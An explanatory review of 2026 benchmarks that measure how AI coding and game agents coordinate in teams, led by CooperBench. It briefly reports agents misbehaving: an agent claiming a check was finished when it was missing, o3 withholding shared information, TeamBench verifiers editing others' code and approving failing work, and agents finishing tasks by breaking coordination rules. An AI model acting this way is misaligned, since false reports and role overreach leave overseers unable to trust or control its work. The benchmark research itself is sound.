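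The token budgets may not have been fully equal either. Every design reportedly used the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But the single agent and the hybrid team, which combines a planner with direct messages between workers, had almost the same overall success rates (46.6% and 45.2%), while the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The hybrid team must therefore have used far more tokens in total, and the reasoning count presumably left out much of its communication.

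## CooperBench: two coding agents on one codebase

Most of the coding tasks in the comparisons above are one piece of work, so a team has to find a way to split them. *CooperBench*, by Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues at Stanford University and SAP Labs, instead has two agents each add a different feature to the same program, and the features usually touch the same code. In January 2026 the researchers reported that pairs succeeded little more than half as often as one agent that built both features. In later runs with newer models, the loss was similar when the agents could only exchange messages and much smaller when they could also share code.

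### How the benchmark works

The researchers started from 34 pull requests (proposed code changes) that human contributors had written for 12 open-source libraries, nine in Python and one each in TypeScript, Go and Rust. They turned each request into a feature description and then invented further features that someone might plausibly build at the same time, which gave 34 pools with 199 features in total. They wrote the tests for each feature by hand.

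Each pair of features in a pool makes one task, so a pool of *n* features gives *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 tasks, and the 34 pools give 652 in total. The tasks therefore overlap heavily. In a pool of 10, each feature appears in nine tasks, so a flaw in its description or tests affects all nine.

The features are small, averaging 52.3 changed lines in 1.4 files. For every pool, the researchers wrote one combined solution that passes all the tests, which shows that the features can coexist. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

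Each agent works in its own copy of the code and sees only its own feature description. It can edit files, run commands and send messages, which appear in the other agent's next prompt, but it cannot see the other agent's copy. Both agents run on the same model. When they finish, a program merges their changes with git. If the result fails, the program tries keeping both agents' lines, then uses a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

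In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features. Each agent may take up to 100 actions, so a pair may take twice as many in total as the solo agent.

### How two correct patches fail together

One task concerns Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Its `groupby` filter sorts a list into groups, for example users by city. One agent must add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" go in the same group. The other must add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order.

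The reference solutions insert their new options at the same point in the function's header. One adds `case_sensitive: bool = False` and the other adds `reverse: bool = False`. Each solution works alone, but git reports a conflict when they are merged. The first solution also rewrites the line that closes the header, so keeping both sets of lines would leave two closing lines, which is not valid Python. To resolve the conflict, someone has to write a header that contains both options.

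The two agents exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about who would edit which lines. The first agent added `case_sensitive` with the correct default, `False`. The second added both options to its own copy to prevent a conflict, and told its partner that `case_sensitive` defaulted to `True`. The first agent did not correct the mistake, and the task failed.

The researchers call this a gap between spatial coordination (where to edit) and semantic coordination (what the code should do). They argue that one message naming the default would have prevented the failure. But they also report that the first agent had already said the default should be `False`, so the second agent may have had the information and not used it.

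The prompt may also have contributed. It told the agents to share exact line ranges and to "coordinate line-by-line to ensure no overlap", but it did not ask them to agree on names, defaults or behavior. The researchers revised the prompt several times and report only marginal gains, but the revisions they describe dealt with overlapping edits, late planning and missing status updates.

Two patches can also clash in how they behave. In another failed task, one agent renamed a function from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it accept a list of files, while the other agent kept building on the old version. The merged program crashed because it passed a list where the code needed a single name.

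### Success rates alone and in pairs

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 652 in the January study. The last column is the pair's count divided by the solo agent's.

| Model | One agent | Pair | Pair ÷ one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 0.55 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 0.62 |
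| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 0.73 |

The paper's summary reports a 25% success rate for pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, half the solo rate, which is slightly worse than these counts show. The abstract reports an average drop of 30%, which is too small, since pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents across all five models.

The researchers also report that the gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty. They measure difficulty by how many of the five models failed the task alone. On tasks that no model solved alone, the solo score is zero and a pair cannot score lower, so the narrow gap on the hardest tasks is partly a result of how difficulty is measured.

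In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall would happen even without coordination problems, because more tests would have to pass. If the features succeed independently, 68.6% for two implies about 83% for each, which predicts 57% for three features and 47% for four, well above the observed rates.

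### What the messages achieved

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and status updates. To measure the effect of messaging, the researchers ran the pairs again without the message tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first with git's ordinary merge alone and then with all three merge steps.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, messages |
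|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

CooperBench concludes that messages between the agents reduce merge conflicts but do not raise the success rate, though the second finding depends on the scoring. With an ordinary merge, messages noticeably helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The advantage vanished once later merge steps, which include a repair program, fixed many of the same conflicts for pairs that had not exchanged messages.

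Merge conflict rates also varied with what the agents wrote. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the pair had a merge conflict 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file paths. These are correlations, and an easy task might produce both early plans and clean merges.

### Expectation, commitment and communication failures

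The researchers listed ten visible symptoms of failure, such as duplicated work or unanswered questions, and had GPT-5 label every failed run by symptom. Human experts agreed with the labels on 48 of 50 runs. The researchers then read 50 failed runs themselves and sorted the underlying causes into three groups.

**Expectation failures (42%)** occur when one agent clearly announces its work and the other proceeds as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent said it would call its partner's function `get_global_filters()`, and the partner said exactly where it would add the matching code. The first agent then wrote its part as if the partner's code would be absent, and the merge failed.

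**Commitment failures (32%)** occur when an agent does not do what it promised. In one case, an agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have noticed because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

**Communication failures (26%)** are breakdowns in the agents' conversation. In one case, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so both continued on their own assumptions.

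With only 50 runs, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56% for expectation failures and from 16% to 40% for communication failures, so the ranking is uncertain. The groups also overlap. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange in which an agent warns its partner not to add a piece of code to its branch because it would cause a conflict. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including that piece. The partner's version had an error, and the merged program failed its tests. This could be called a failure to answer a warning or a failure to take account of it.

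The researchers suggest that training is part of the cause. Developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check, but an agent working in a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's word. They did not test this hypothesis. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that social intelligence, more than coding skill, is the main bottleneck.

### Did people do better on the same tasks?

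The January paper contrasts agents with human teams, in which it says extra members usually raise productivity. The *CooperBench* abstract for a workshop at the April ICLR conference repeats the contrast. Neither reports results for human pairs on these tasks, so at that point the comparison rested on general claims about teams.

The October 2026 version of *CooperBench*, for the COLM conference, does include human pairs. According to its abstract, pairs of developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. If that means literally ten tasks, the true human rate could be from about 60% to 98%, still far above the agents' rate.

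The researchers take this as proof that the overhead of splitting the work is not the root cause. It shows that two people can do most of these tasks through the same narrow channel, but testing whether they lose anything by splitting the work would require a comparison with developers who each built both features alone.

The October abstract also reports that the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Its revised list of causes adds that agents have trouble using version control tools to coordinate as they work.

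### Do developers use agents this way?

Giving each agent a separate copy of the codebase is realistic. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes git worktrees as the cornerstone of parallel work with agents. A worktree is a linked folder that gives each agent its own files and branch while all the agents share one project history.

Giving agents separate worktrees can also help. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested a central manager that assigns work to several agents. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, the team scored 63.3 with worktrees and 55.5 when everyone edited the same files, while a single agent scored 57.2. The team with worktrees took about two and a half times as many steps as the single agent, so part of its lead may come from extra computation.

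CooperBench's January setup is less typical in how work on the copies is supervised and combined. Nobody is responsible for combining the work. The agents submit their changes, the scoring program merges them, and neither agent runs the merged code. A developer would normally merge the branches, run the tests and send any errors back. In ordinary coding sessions, people also intervene before the merge. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real sessions in which users clarify goals and correct mistakes over several turns.

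A sensible manager would also avoid assigning two overlapping features at once, or would have one agent wait for the other. CooperBench therefore tests how well agents cope with an awkward division of work, and the gap it measures is probably larger than the loss a developer would see in everyday use.

### Reruns with GPT-5.5

The *CooperBench* software now offers two other ways to organize the agents. In the first, which is off by default, the two agents can also fetch and merge each other's branches through git. In the second, a lead agent and a member agent share a task list and a folder, and the lead combines their work.

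*docs* (ProKil, 2026), a report filed with the benchmark's code, compared these settings on a subset of 50 tasks. The maintainers then published results for the whole benchmark in CooperBench (2026). Both evaluations used GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Setting | 50-task subset | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with messages only | 13 of 50 (26%) | not run |
| One agent | 24 of 50 (48%) | 362 of 652 (56%) |
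| Pair with messages and git | 28 of 50 (56%) | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| Lead and member | 31 of 50 (62%) | 390 of 636 (61%) |

Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages did about half as well as one agent, much like GPT-5 pairs in January. Giving the agents access to each other's code closed most of the gap. However, the May version scores conflicts differently. It tests only the first agent's patch, without the earlier version's repair steps, which makes the scoring harder on pairs that cannot share code.

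The subset is also too small to rank settings with close scores. In a second run on the same 50 tasks, one agent solved 27 and a pair with git solved 25, which reverses the order in the table. The full benchmark is more reliable, and on it one agent scored five points above the pair with git and five points below the lead and member.

ProKil removed parts of the lead-and-member setup one at a time. Without the shared folder, the team's score fell from 31 to 15, and without the task list it fell to 20. Removing a formal system for requests and replies raised the score to 35. ProKil concluded that most of the benefit comes from sharing code and little from managing the agents.

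Among pairs with git, only 13% produced patches that merged cleanly. Another 32% submitted identical patches. The remaining 56% submitted patches that conflicted, so the program tested only the first agent's patch. Since 51% of pairs passed, at least three quarters of the successes must have come from a single patch in which one agent had combined both features before submitting.

In 72% of failed runs by pairs with git, no tests ran because the submitted code did not apply or could not start. The maintainers write that the bottleneck is integration, not implementation. This seems at odds with Yang's emphasis on social intelligence, although deciding who will combine the work is also a coordination problem.

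In one trial, GPT-5.5 agents fetched each other's branches but never merged them, and neither feature passed. After the maintainers rewrote the prompt to say that merging was required, the agents merged, and the code passed 33 of 34 tests. This result comes from one task, but it weakens the claim by Khatua and colleagues that better prompts help little.

Errors in the scoring program have also looked like failures of teamwork. In another trial, two agents merged their work so thoroughly that they submitted the same 243-line patch. The program could not apply the second copy on top of the first, so it marked the pair as failing. Once the maintainers fixed this, both features passed.

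Splitting the job saved little time. The median task took 3 minutes 50 seconds with one agent, 3 minutes 26 seconds with a pair using git, and 4 minutes 23 seconds with a lead and member. The lead kept working for about two minutes after the member finished. The pair used about 1.6 times as much total agent time as one agent, and the lead and member used about 1.7 times as much. Codex did not record tokens in these runs, so the settings can't be compared at an equal token budget.

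### An audit of the tasks

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that a program enforces. For example, a rule might require a second agent to review any change to a shared function. While running the system on CooperBench, they audited the tasks and judged 183 of the 652 defective. In one feature, an option is named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the tests, which affects nine tasks. Another feature's tests require the exact words "Editing failed", which are not in its description, and this affects 11 tasks.

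CooperBench's combined reference solutions show that code can pass the tests, but they do not rule out such faults, because their writers knew what the tests required.

Faulty tests lower the scores of single agents as well as pairs, so they don't explain the gap. When Du and colleagues recalculated the GPT-5.5 scores without the 183 tasks, the single agent's score rose from 55.5% to 66.3%, and the score of the pair with git rose from 50.5% to 59.1%.

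The audit affects how Relic compares with its rivals. Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks left after the audit, compared with 74.4% for the GPT-5.5 lead and member. Before the exclusions, the two were nearly equal on the 616 tasks for which Relic had a score, at 63.0% and 63.5%. Relic had solved 17 of the 147 scored tasks that the audit removed, while the GPT-5.5 settings had each solved between 39 and 42. The audit may be right about the defects, but the exclusions favored Relic, and the two systems ran on different models.

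A fairer test used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, on 47 tasks. A single agent solved 26, a plain pair solved 13, and a Relic pair solved 28. The drop from 26 to 13 confirms the January finding with a newer model. Relic recovered the loss, but its two-task lead over the single agent could easily be due to chance. The Relic agents also reviewed each other's work and agreed on one merged version before submitting. Those steps alone might explain the recovery, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the learned rules.

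The audit also bears on the human result. Du and colleagues consider 111 of the defects definite. These affect 17% of all tasks, so a random sample of ten would usually include one or two. People who solved nine out of ten either were given few of these tasks or guessed what the tests required.

Other tools try to prevent clashes. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system in which agents declare the changes they intend to make, and a program checks whether those changes are compatible. Its designers had planned a trial on 30 CooperBench tasks but had not yet run it when they published the design in July.

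## ALEM, AgentWorld and the Moltbook archive: separating coordination from skill

CooperBench compares a pair of agents with one agent that does the whole job, so it measures how much the pair loses by splitting the work. But when a pair fails, the score doesn't show whether the agents wrote bad code or coordinated badly. Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure coordination apart from individual ability. ALEM scores joint tasks separately from ordinary ones. AgentWorld uses a model judge to trace which actions led to a success. A study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, compares discussions among several agents with threads written by one.

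### ALEM's survival world

ALEM puts three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) in a survival game modeled on Craftax, an earlier test environment. They gather wood, craft tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. Tessera and colleagues generate new joint tasks for each game, so agents cannot memorize where they will need to cooperate.

In a synchronous task, several agents must act on the same target in the same step, such as three agents chopping a tree together from different sides. The hard version fails without enough agents, while in the soft version one agent can try alone for a smaller reward. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it a few steps later.

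A single number, α, sets how difficult it is to cooperate.

| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover window, in steps | 9 to 17 | 5 to 10 | 3 to 6 |
| Chance that a lone agent fails a soft task | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same at every setting, so a lower score on Hard should reflect the difficulty of cooperating rather than a harsher world.

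The team earns points the first time any member unlocks an achievement. Ordinary achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, are worth up to 217 points, and joint ones up to 159. On Hard, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8% of the base points and 17.5% of the coordination points, so its total score was

(0.138 × 217 + 0.175 × 159) ÷ 376 = 15.4%

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4

The table gives scores on Hard, in percent of the maximum.

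| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

On ALEM's Hard setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training in the game, matched reinforcement-learning agents that had learned it by trial and error over a billion steps. But Gemini had help that they lacked, because its prompt explained the rules and described nearby joint tasks in words. The trained agents had a higher coordination score on Easy (22.0 against 18.0), and Gemini had a higher one on Medium (23.4 against 19.8).

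GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the language models at every difficulty, but on Hard its coordination score was less than half that of Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Its agents did help one another, trading resources more often than Gemini's agents (48.9 times against 29.3), but they revived fallen teammates about half as often (3.4 against 6.9). Trading requires little timing because agents can give resources at any distance, while a synchronous task requires everyone to be in position in the same step.

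The coordination and base scores are not fully independent. Joint mining of diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, so a team with weak basic skills never reaches some joint tasks. Time spent on joint tasks also leaves less for ordinary ones. Tessera and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B with the rules of the ordinary game alone, and then with ALEM's coordination rules and cues added. With the additions, its coordination score rose from 0.7 to 8.8, but its base score fell from 10.1 to 7.3. GPT-5.4's low coordination score may therefore partly reflect a focus on ordinary achievements.

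The same trade-off complicates a test in which Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the base points when playing alone and 7.3% in the full game with teammates. Tessera and colleagues take the drop as evidence that ALEM's team structure adds difficulty of its own. Part of the drop may come from time the team spent earning coordination points, which this comparison doesn't count.

Making cooperation harder barely changed most models' scores. Their average total was about 6% at all three settings, which suggests that they coordinated too rarely for the setting to matter. Three of the researchers formed the human team and played only 455 of the possible 10,000 steps in two hours. Their lead over Gemini came almost entirely from base tasks.

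### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the agents' setup on Hard. Each cell gives the coordination score followed by the base score.

| Setup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.5 / 13.8 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 / 11.6 | 3.8 / 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 / 13.6 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7 / 10.3 | 5.5 / 4.6 |

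Removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score by about 70% but its base score by only 16%. This is good evidence that the coordination score measures something that depends on teammates. Removing reasoning, a more general ability, lowered both scores for both models.

The agents' messages mostly announced plans and assigned jobs, and fewer than 2% contained a question. In one game, a Gemini agent picked out a tree that needed three agents, told each teammate which side to stand on, and asked them to wait until everyone was ready. A model judge that was not shown which model wrote each message classified 35.7% of Gemini's messages as coordinating timing, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's.

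The private notes helped Gemini, though less than messages did, and barely changed Gemma's coordination. Gemini wrote a multi-step plan in 68.7% of its notes, while Gemma usually wrote down its position and its teammates' status, much of which the next observation would repeat.

### Teams that mix models

Tessera and colleagues also built six teams from different models. They compared each team with the average score its three models had earned when each played with copies of itself. All six teams scored below this baseline on coordination, by 3.3 points on average, but five beat it on ordinary tasks.

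The average of the members' separate scores may be the wrong baseline for a mixed team on joint tasks, since one unreliable partner can make a synchronized action fail for everyone. One mixed team combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models. In single-model teams, the three scored 17.5, 9.5 and 8.8, for an average of 11.9. The mixed team scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner. The 8.6 is close to the weakest model's 8.8, so a weak partner could explain it. The 5.0 is lower, which suggests that the models also had trouble working together or that the roles suited them badly. With 10 games per team, the difference between the two role assignments may also be partly due to chance.

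### Unable or unwilling?

A low coordination score could mean that an agent can't cooperate, or that it can but doesn't. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game to distinguish these cases. Ten agents hold different pieces of information, and each needs pieces from the others to complete its tasks. Agents can send pieces without penalty and keep a copy, and every agent's instructions are to maximize the group's revenue.

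Perfect play yields about 200 tasks, because ten agents can each finish two tasks every two rounds for 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that total, and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. Having a program send all the requests tested only the agents' willingness to answer, while having a program answer them all tested only the agents' skill at asking and finishing tasks.

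| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |

By this test, o3 could play the game but did not share information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared it but played badly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withhold information even when they gain nothing by doing so, and the agents' private reasoning in some runs supports this.

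The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 94.6% of requests truthfully in the normal game, so it does not appear to have been withholding information, yet it did much worse when the program made the requests. The program sends every possible request to every holder in every round, and some of the failures may come from agents that could not keep up with the volume. All the models in the study date from 2025.

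### Tasks that no agent can finish alone

Another approach is to design tasks that force agents to cooperate. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with file permissions. A planner can read the full requirements but not change any files, an executor can change files but sees only a short brief, and a verifier decides whether the work passes. The operating system enforces these limits, so no agent can do the whole job alone.

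They measure how much the team recovers of what an agent loses without the full requirements:

Teamwork Necessity Index = (team − restricted agent) ÷ (unrestricted agent − restricted agent)

If a restricted agent scores 40, an unrestricted one 70 and the team 55, the index is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5, so the team recovered half of the loss.

Teams whose roles existed only in their prompts passed about as often as teams with enforced roles, but pass rates alone don't show how the agents behaved. Verifiers in the prompt-only teams tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement. The verifiers also approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests.

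On 155 tasks, the TeamBench teams scored about the same on average as one unrestricted agent. They gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the lone agent had scored lowest and lost 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where it had scored highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help where a single agent struggles, but chance could produce some of the same pattern. A task where the lone agent had an unlucky run lands in the lowest group, and almost any second attempt at it would look like an improvement. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and measuring the gain against another set would remove this effect.

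*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an online role-playing game instead. Five people wrote 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. In one task, lumberjacks in a forest and miners in the mountains must bring materials to a crafter, who makes a pickaxe. Each round, every agent takes one action, such as harvesting, trading or sending a chat message. Agents can't see one another's observations or plans. At the end, a program checks whether the team succeeded.

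Gemini 3 Flash did best of the four main models and solved 52.0% of the tasks, while DeepSeek R1-70B solved the fewest, 20.0%.

For a single-agent baseline, Shu and colleagues gave one Gemini 3 Flash agent all the roles and items, and it solved 28.6% of tasks. Agents that acted at random solved 5.7%. Neither percentage is possible with 100 tasks, but they equal 10 and 2 tasks out of 35, the size of a subset the researchers used for other experiments. The team solved 19 tasks in that subset (54.3%), so the fairer comparison is probably 19 against 10. A team of ten also takes ten actions in a round, while a lone agent takes one. AgentWorld's rules require cooperation by dividing up skills and items, but the baseline does not show how much of the team's lead came from cooperating well.

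### Causal Collaboration Effectiveness

AgentWorld's second measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the share of a team's actions that contributed to its success. A model judge first identifies the final actions that achieved the goal. It then goes back one round at a time and marks every action that enabled an action it has already marked. If *C* is the set of marked actions and *T* the set of all actions, then

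CCE = |C| ÷ |T|

A failed task scores 0. MultiAgentBench's KPI, by contrast, gives credit for taking part in milestones, whether or not the task succeeds.

Suppose a farmer, a miller and a baker have to produce a loaf of bread, acting in that order in each round. The actions in bold contributed to the loaf.

| Round | Farmer | Miller | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Harvests wheat** | **Tells the farmer where the mill is** | Looks for firewood in a cave and finds none |
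| 2 | **Brings the wheat to the miller** | Waits | **Gathers firewood in the forest** |
| 3 | Harvests more wheat | **Grinds the wheat into flour** | **Lights the oven** |
| 4 | Offers to help | **Gives the flour to the baker** | **Bakes the bread** |

The judge starts with the baking, which needed the flour and the lit oven. The oven needed firewood, and the flour needed the grinding, the delivery of wheat, the harvest and the miller's directions. Eight of the 12 actions contributed, so CCE = 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. If the baker had burned the bread, the score would have been 0, even though the farmer and the miller would have done the same work.

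Gemini 3 Flash had the highest CCE, 0.320. Shu and colleagues take this to mean that less than a third of all agent actions contributed to success. That is misleading because the average counts each failed task as 0, and Gemini 3 Flash teams failed 48% of tasks. In the tasks they solved, 60.9% of their actions contributed on average.

| Model | Tasks solved | Contributing share in solved tasks | CCE over all tasks |
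|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.609 | 0.320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.653 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.571 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | about 0.625 | 0.125 |

DeepSeek's figure of 0.625 is its CCE divided by its success rate. The success rates differ by a factor of 2.6, but the shares in solved tasks all lie between 0.57 and 0.65, so the overall CCE mostly reflects the success rate. The share in solved tasks is more informative about how a team worked, although models that solve fewer tasks may be solving only the easier ones.

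### Waste or necessary exploration?

Even when the team succeeded, about 40% of actions did not contribute, and some of those were plainly wasted. Shu and colleagues found 61 communication errors in Gemini's messages. Of these, 23 were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after a teammate had already used them to make the staff.

Other actions only look wasteful in hindsight. In the example above, the baker's search of the cave counts against the team because the cave was empty, but the baker could not have known that. A fair judgment would depend on whether the action was sensible given what the agent knew at the time, which CCE does not measure. The judge's instructions are lenient toward actions that helped even slightly, but a search that found nothing will often count as useless.

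The rules of the game also lower the score. Every agent has to act in every round, so an agent waiting for a delivery adds an action that contributes nothing. In a relay where only one of *N* agents has useful work in each round, even a perfect team would score 1 ÷ *N*, which Shu and colleagues interpret as a sign that one agent did everything. Comparing a team's score with an expert team's score on the same task would show how much of the shortfall the team could have avoided.

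The judge decides which actions caused an outcome by reading the game record, and nobody replays the game without an action to see whether the team would still succeed. One person labeled 84 actions and agreed with the judge on 82% of them. Two other judge models ranked the four agent models in the same order, although Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.294 to 0.241 with one of them.

### Scoring from the event log

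A judge is unnecessary if the researchers define good coordination precisely enough for a program to check. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, did so for 897 simulated household tasks of four kinds: dividing up chores, doing steps in order, sharing a tool and passing objects along. For a shared tool such as a knife, the score is

(1 − collisions ÷ attempts to take the tool) × (reference length ÷ actual length)

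with the second factor capped at 1. If agents reach for the knife five times, collide once and take 12 steps where 10 would do, they score 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.67.

GPT-5.6-sol solved 84.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 78.5%. Success and rule-following often diverged. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 63.1% of its tasks but followed the coordination rules in only 47.2%, so it completed some tasks by breaking the rules. Conversely, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.73 on sharing a tool but completed only 1.3% of those tasks, so a high coordination score means little without the success rate.

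These headline results also come from a setup in which one central planner sees every agent's observations and picks all their actions, so they measure planning for a team more than coordination between agents. On a subset of 240 tasks, four models solved 48.0% with a central planner, 39.6% with separate agents that could send messages, and 36.7% with separate agents that could not.

### MAC-Bench: the newest figures

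MAC-Bench, from November 2026, is the newest of these benchmarks. Each task has three to ten branches that depend on one another's results or change the same files and records, so the work itself requires coordination. Chen and colleagues do not assign roles or restrict what any agent can do.

Of the four teams Chen and colleagues tested, only Meta-Team made more progress than a single agent. It fully solved three of the 48 tasks with GPT-6 Luna and two with DeepSeek-Flash, while the single agent solved two with GPT-6 Luna and three with DeepSeek-Flash. Reference solutions pass all 48 tasks, so the tasks are solvable. The models might do better with stronger settings, because Chen and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for both.

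Meta-Team's lead in progress, 4.9 points with GPT-6 Luna and 2.0 with DeepSeek-Flash, is also uncertain. Meta-Team had adapted its organization on practice tasks before the test, and each system attempted each task only once. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) shows how much chance can affect such comparisons. On a customer-service benchmark, the measured gap between setups that should perform equally ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points over two sets of runs.

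Chen and colleagues also checked whether the branches of nine business tasks fitted together. For Meta-Team with DeepSeek-Flash, 35.6% of the dependencies between branches held, 8.9% were inconsistent, and 55.6% lacked at least one required output. An output may be missing because an agent could not do its own part, so most of these failures are not clear evidence of poor coordination. The inconsistent cases are better evidence. In one task, different agents handled the bookings and the calendars of 20 volunteers, and the dates for six volunteers still disagreed after a round of corrections.

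### The Moltbook archive

ALEM, AgentWorld and MAC-Bench assign tasks. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, instead looked for cooperation that nobody requested. Moltbook is a site similar to Reddit where only AI agents may post, comment and vote. A public archive of the site covers 90,704 active agents and about 2.73 million interactions between January 28 and February 20, 2026.

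Most of these agents hardly interacted. When Yee and Koh grouped them by their position in the network, 93.5% fell into a single cluster of agents with little activity. From 60,045 technical threads, the researchers picked out cooperative events, which had to meet four criteria:

- at least three agents took part;
- the thread had at least five comments;
- it contained at least one technical keyword, for example from programming or debugging;
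- it lasted at least 30 minutes.

Only 164 threads qualified. None of the criteria requires a shared goal, so a half-hour chat about debugging among three agents counts as a cooperative event even if they aren't trying to solve anything.

Yee and Koh scored each thread from 0 to 1 using four weighted components and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Eleven threads, or 6.7%, succeeded.

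| Part | Weight | Average in the 11 successes | Average in the other 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thread contains code | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Quality of the comments | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| The code includes tests | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The code is valid Python | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

Yee and Koh matched each cooperative event with up to five threads written by a single agent in the same community, with nearly the same number of comments. The cooperative events scored much lower, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) of −0.88. They attribute the difference to severe coordination overhead.

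### How the score and human steering affect the result

Seventy percent of the score depends on code. A thread without code can earn at most 0.30 for its comments, so it cannot succeed even if the agents work out the cause of a bug together and explain the fix in words. Correct code in other languages, such as JavaScript, will usually fail the Python check and lose 0.20. The comment score is a rough proxy based on length and on a program that rates how positive the wording is, so a blunt but correct bug report could score lower than cheerful agreement.

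Yee and Koh call the weights heuristic and suggest replacing them with a rubric that people have validated. Different weights might shrink or reverse the gap, but readers cannot recalculate the comparison because the paper gives the four parts only for cooperative threads.

Threads matched by community and length can still differ in purpose. An agent that posts alone may be publishing a finished program, while a group may be discussing an open question. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the group threads probably involve harder problems. Since nobody gave the groups and lone agents the same task, the gap of −0.88 may reflect the difference between publishing and discussing more than the harm from coordination.

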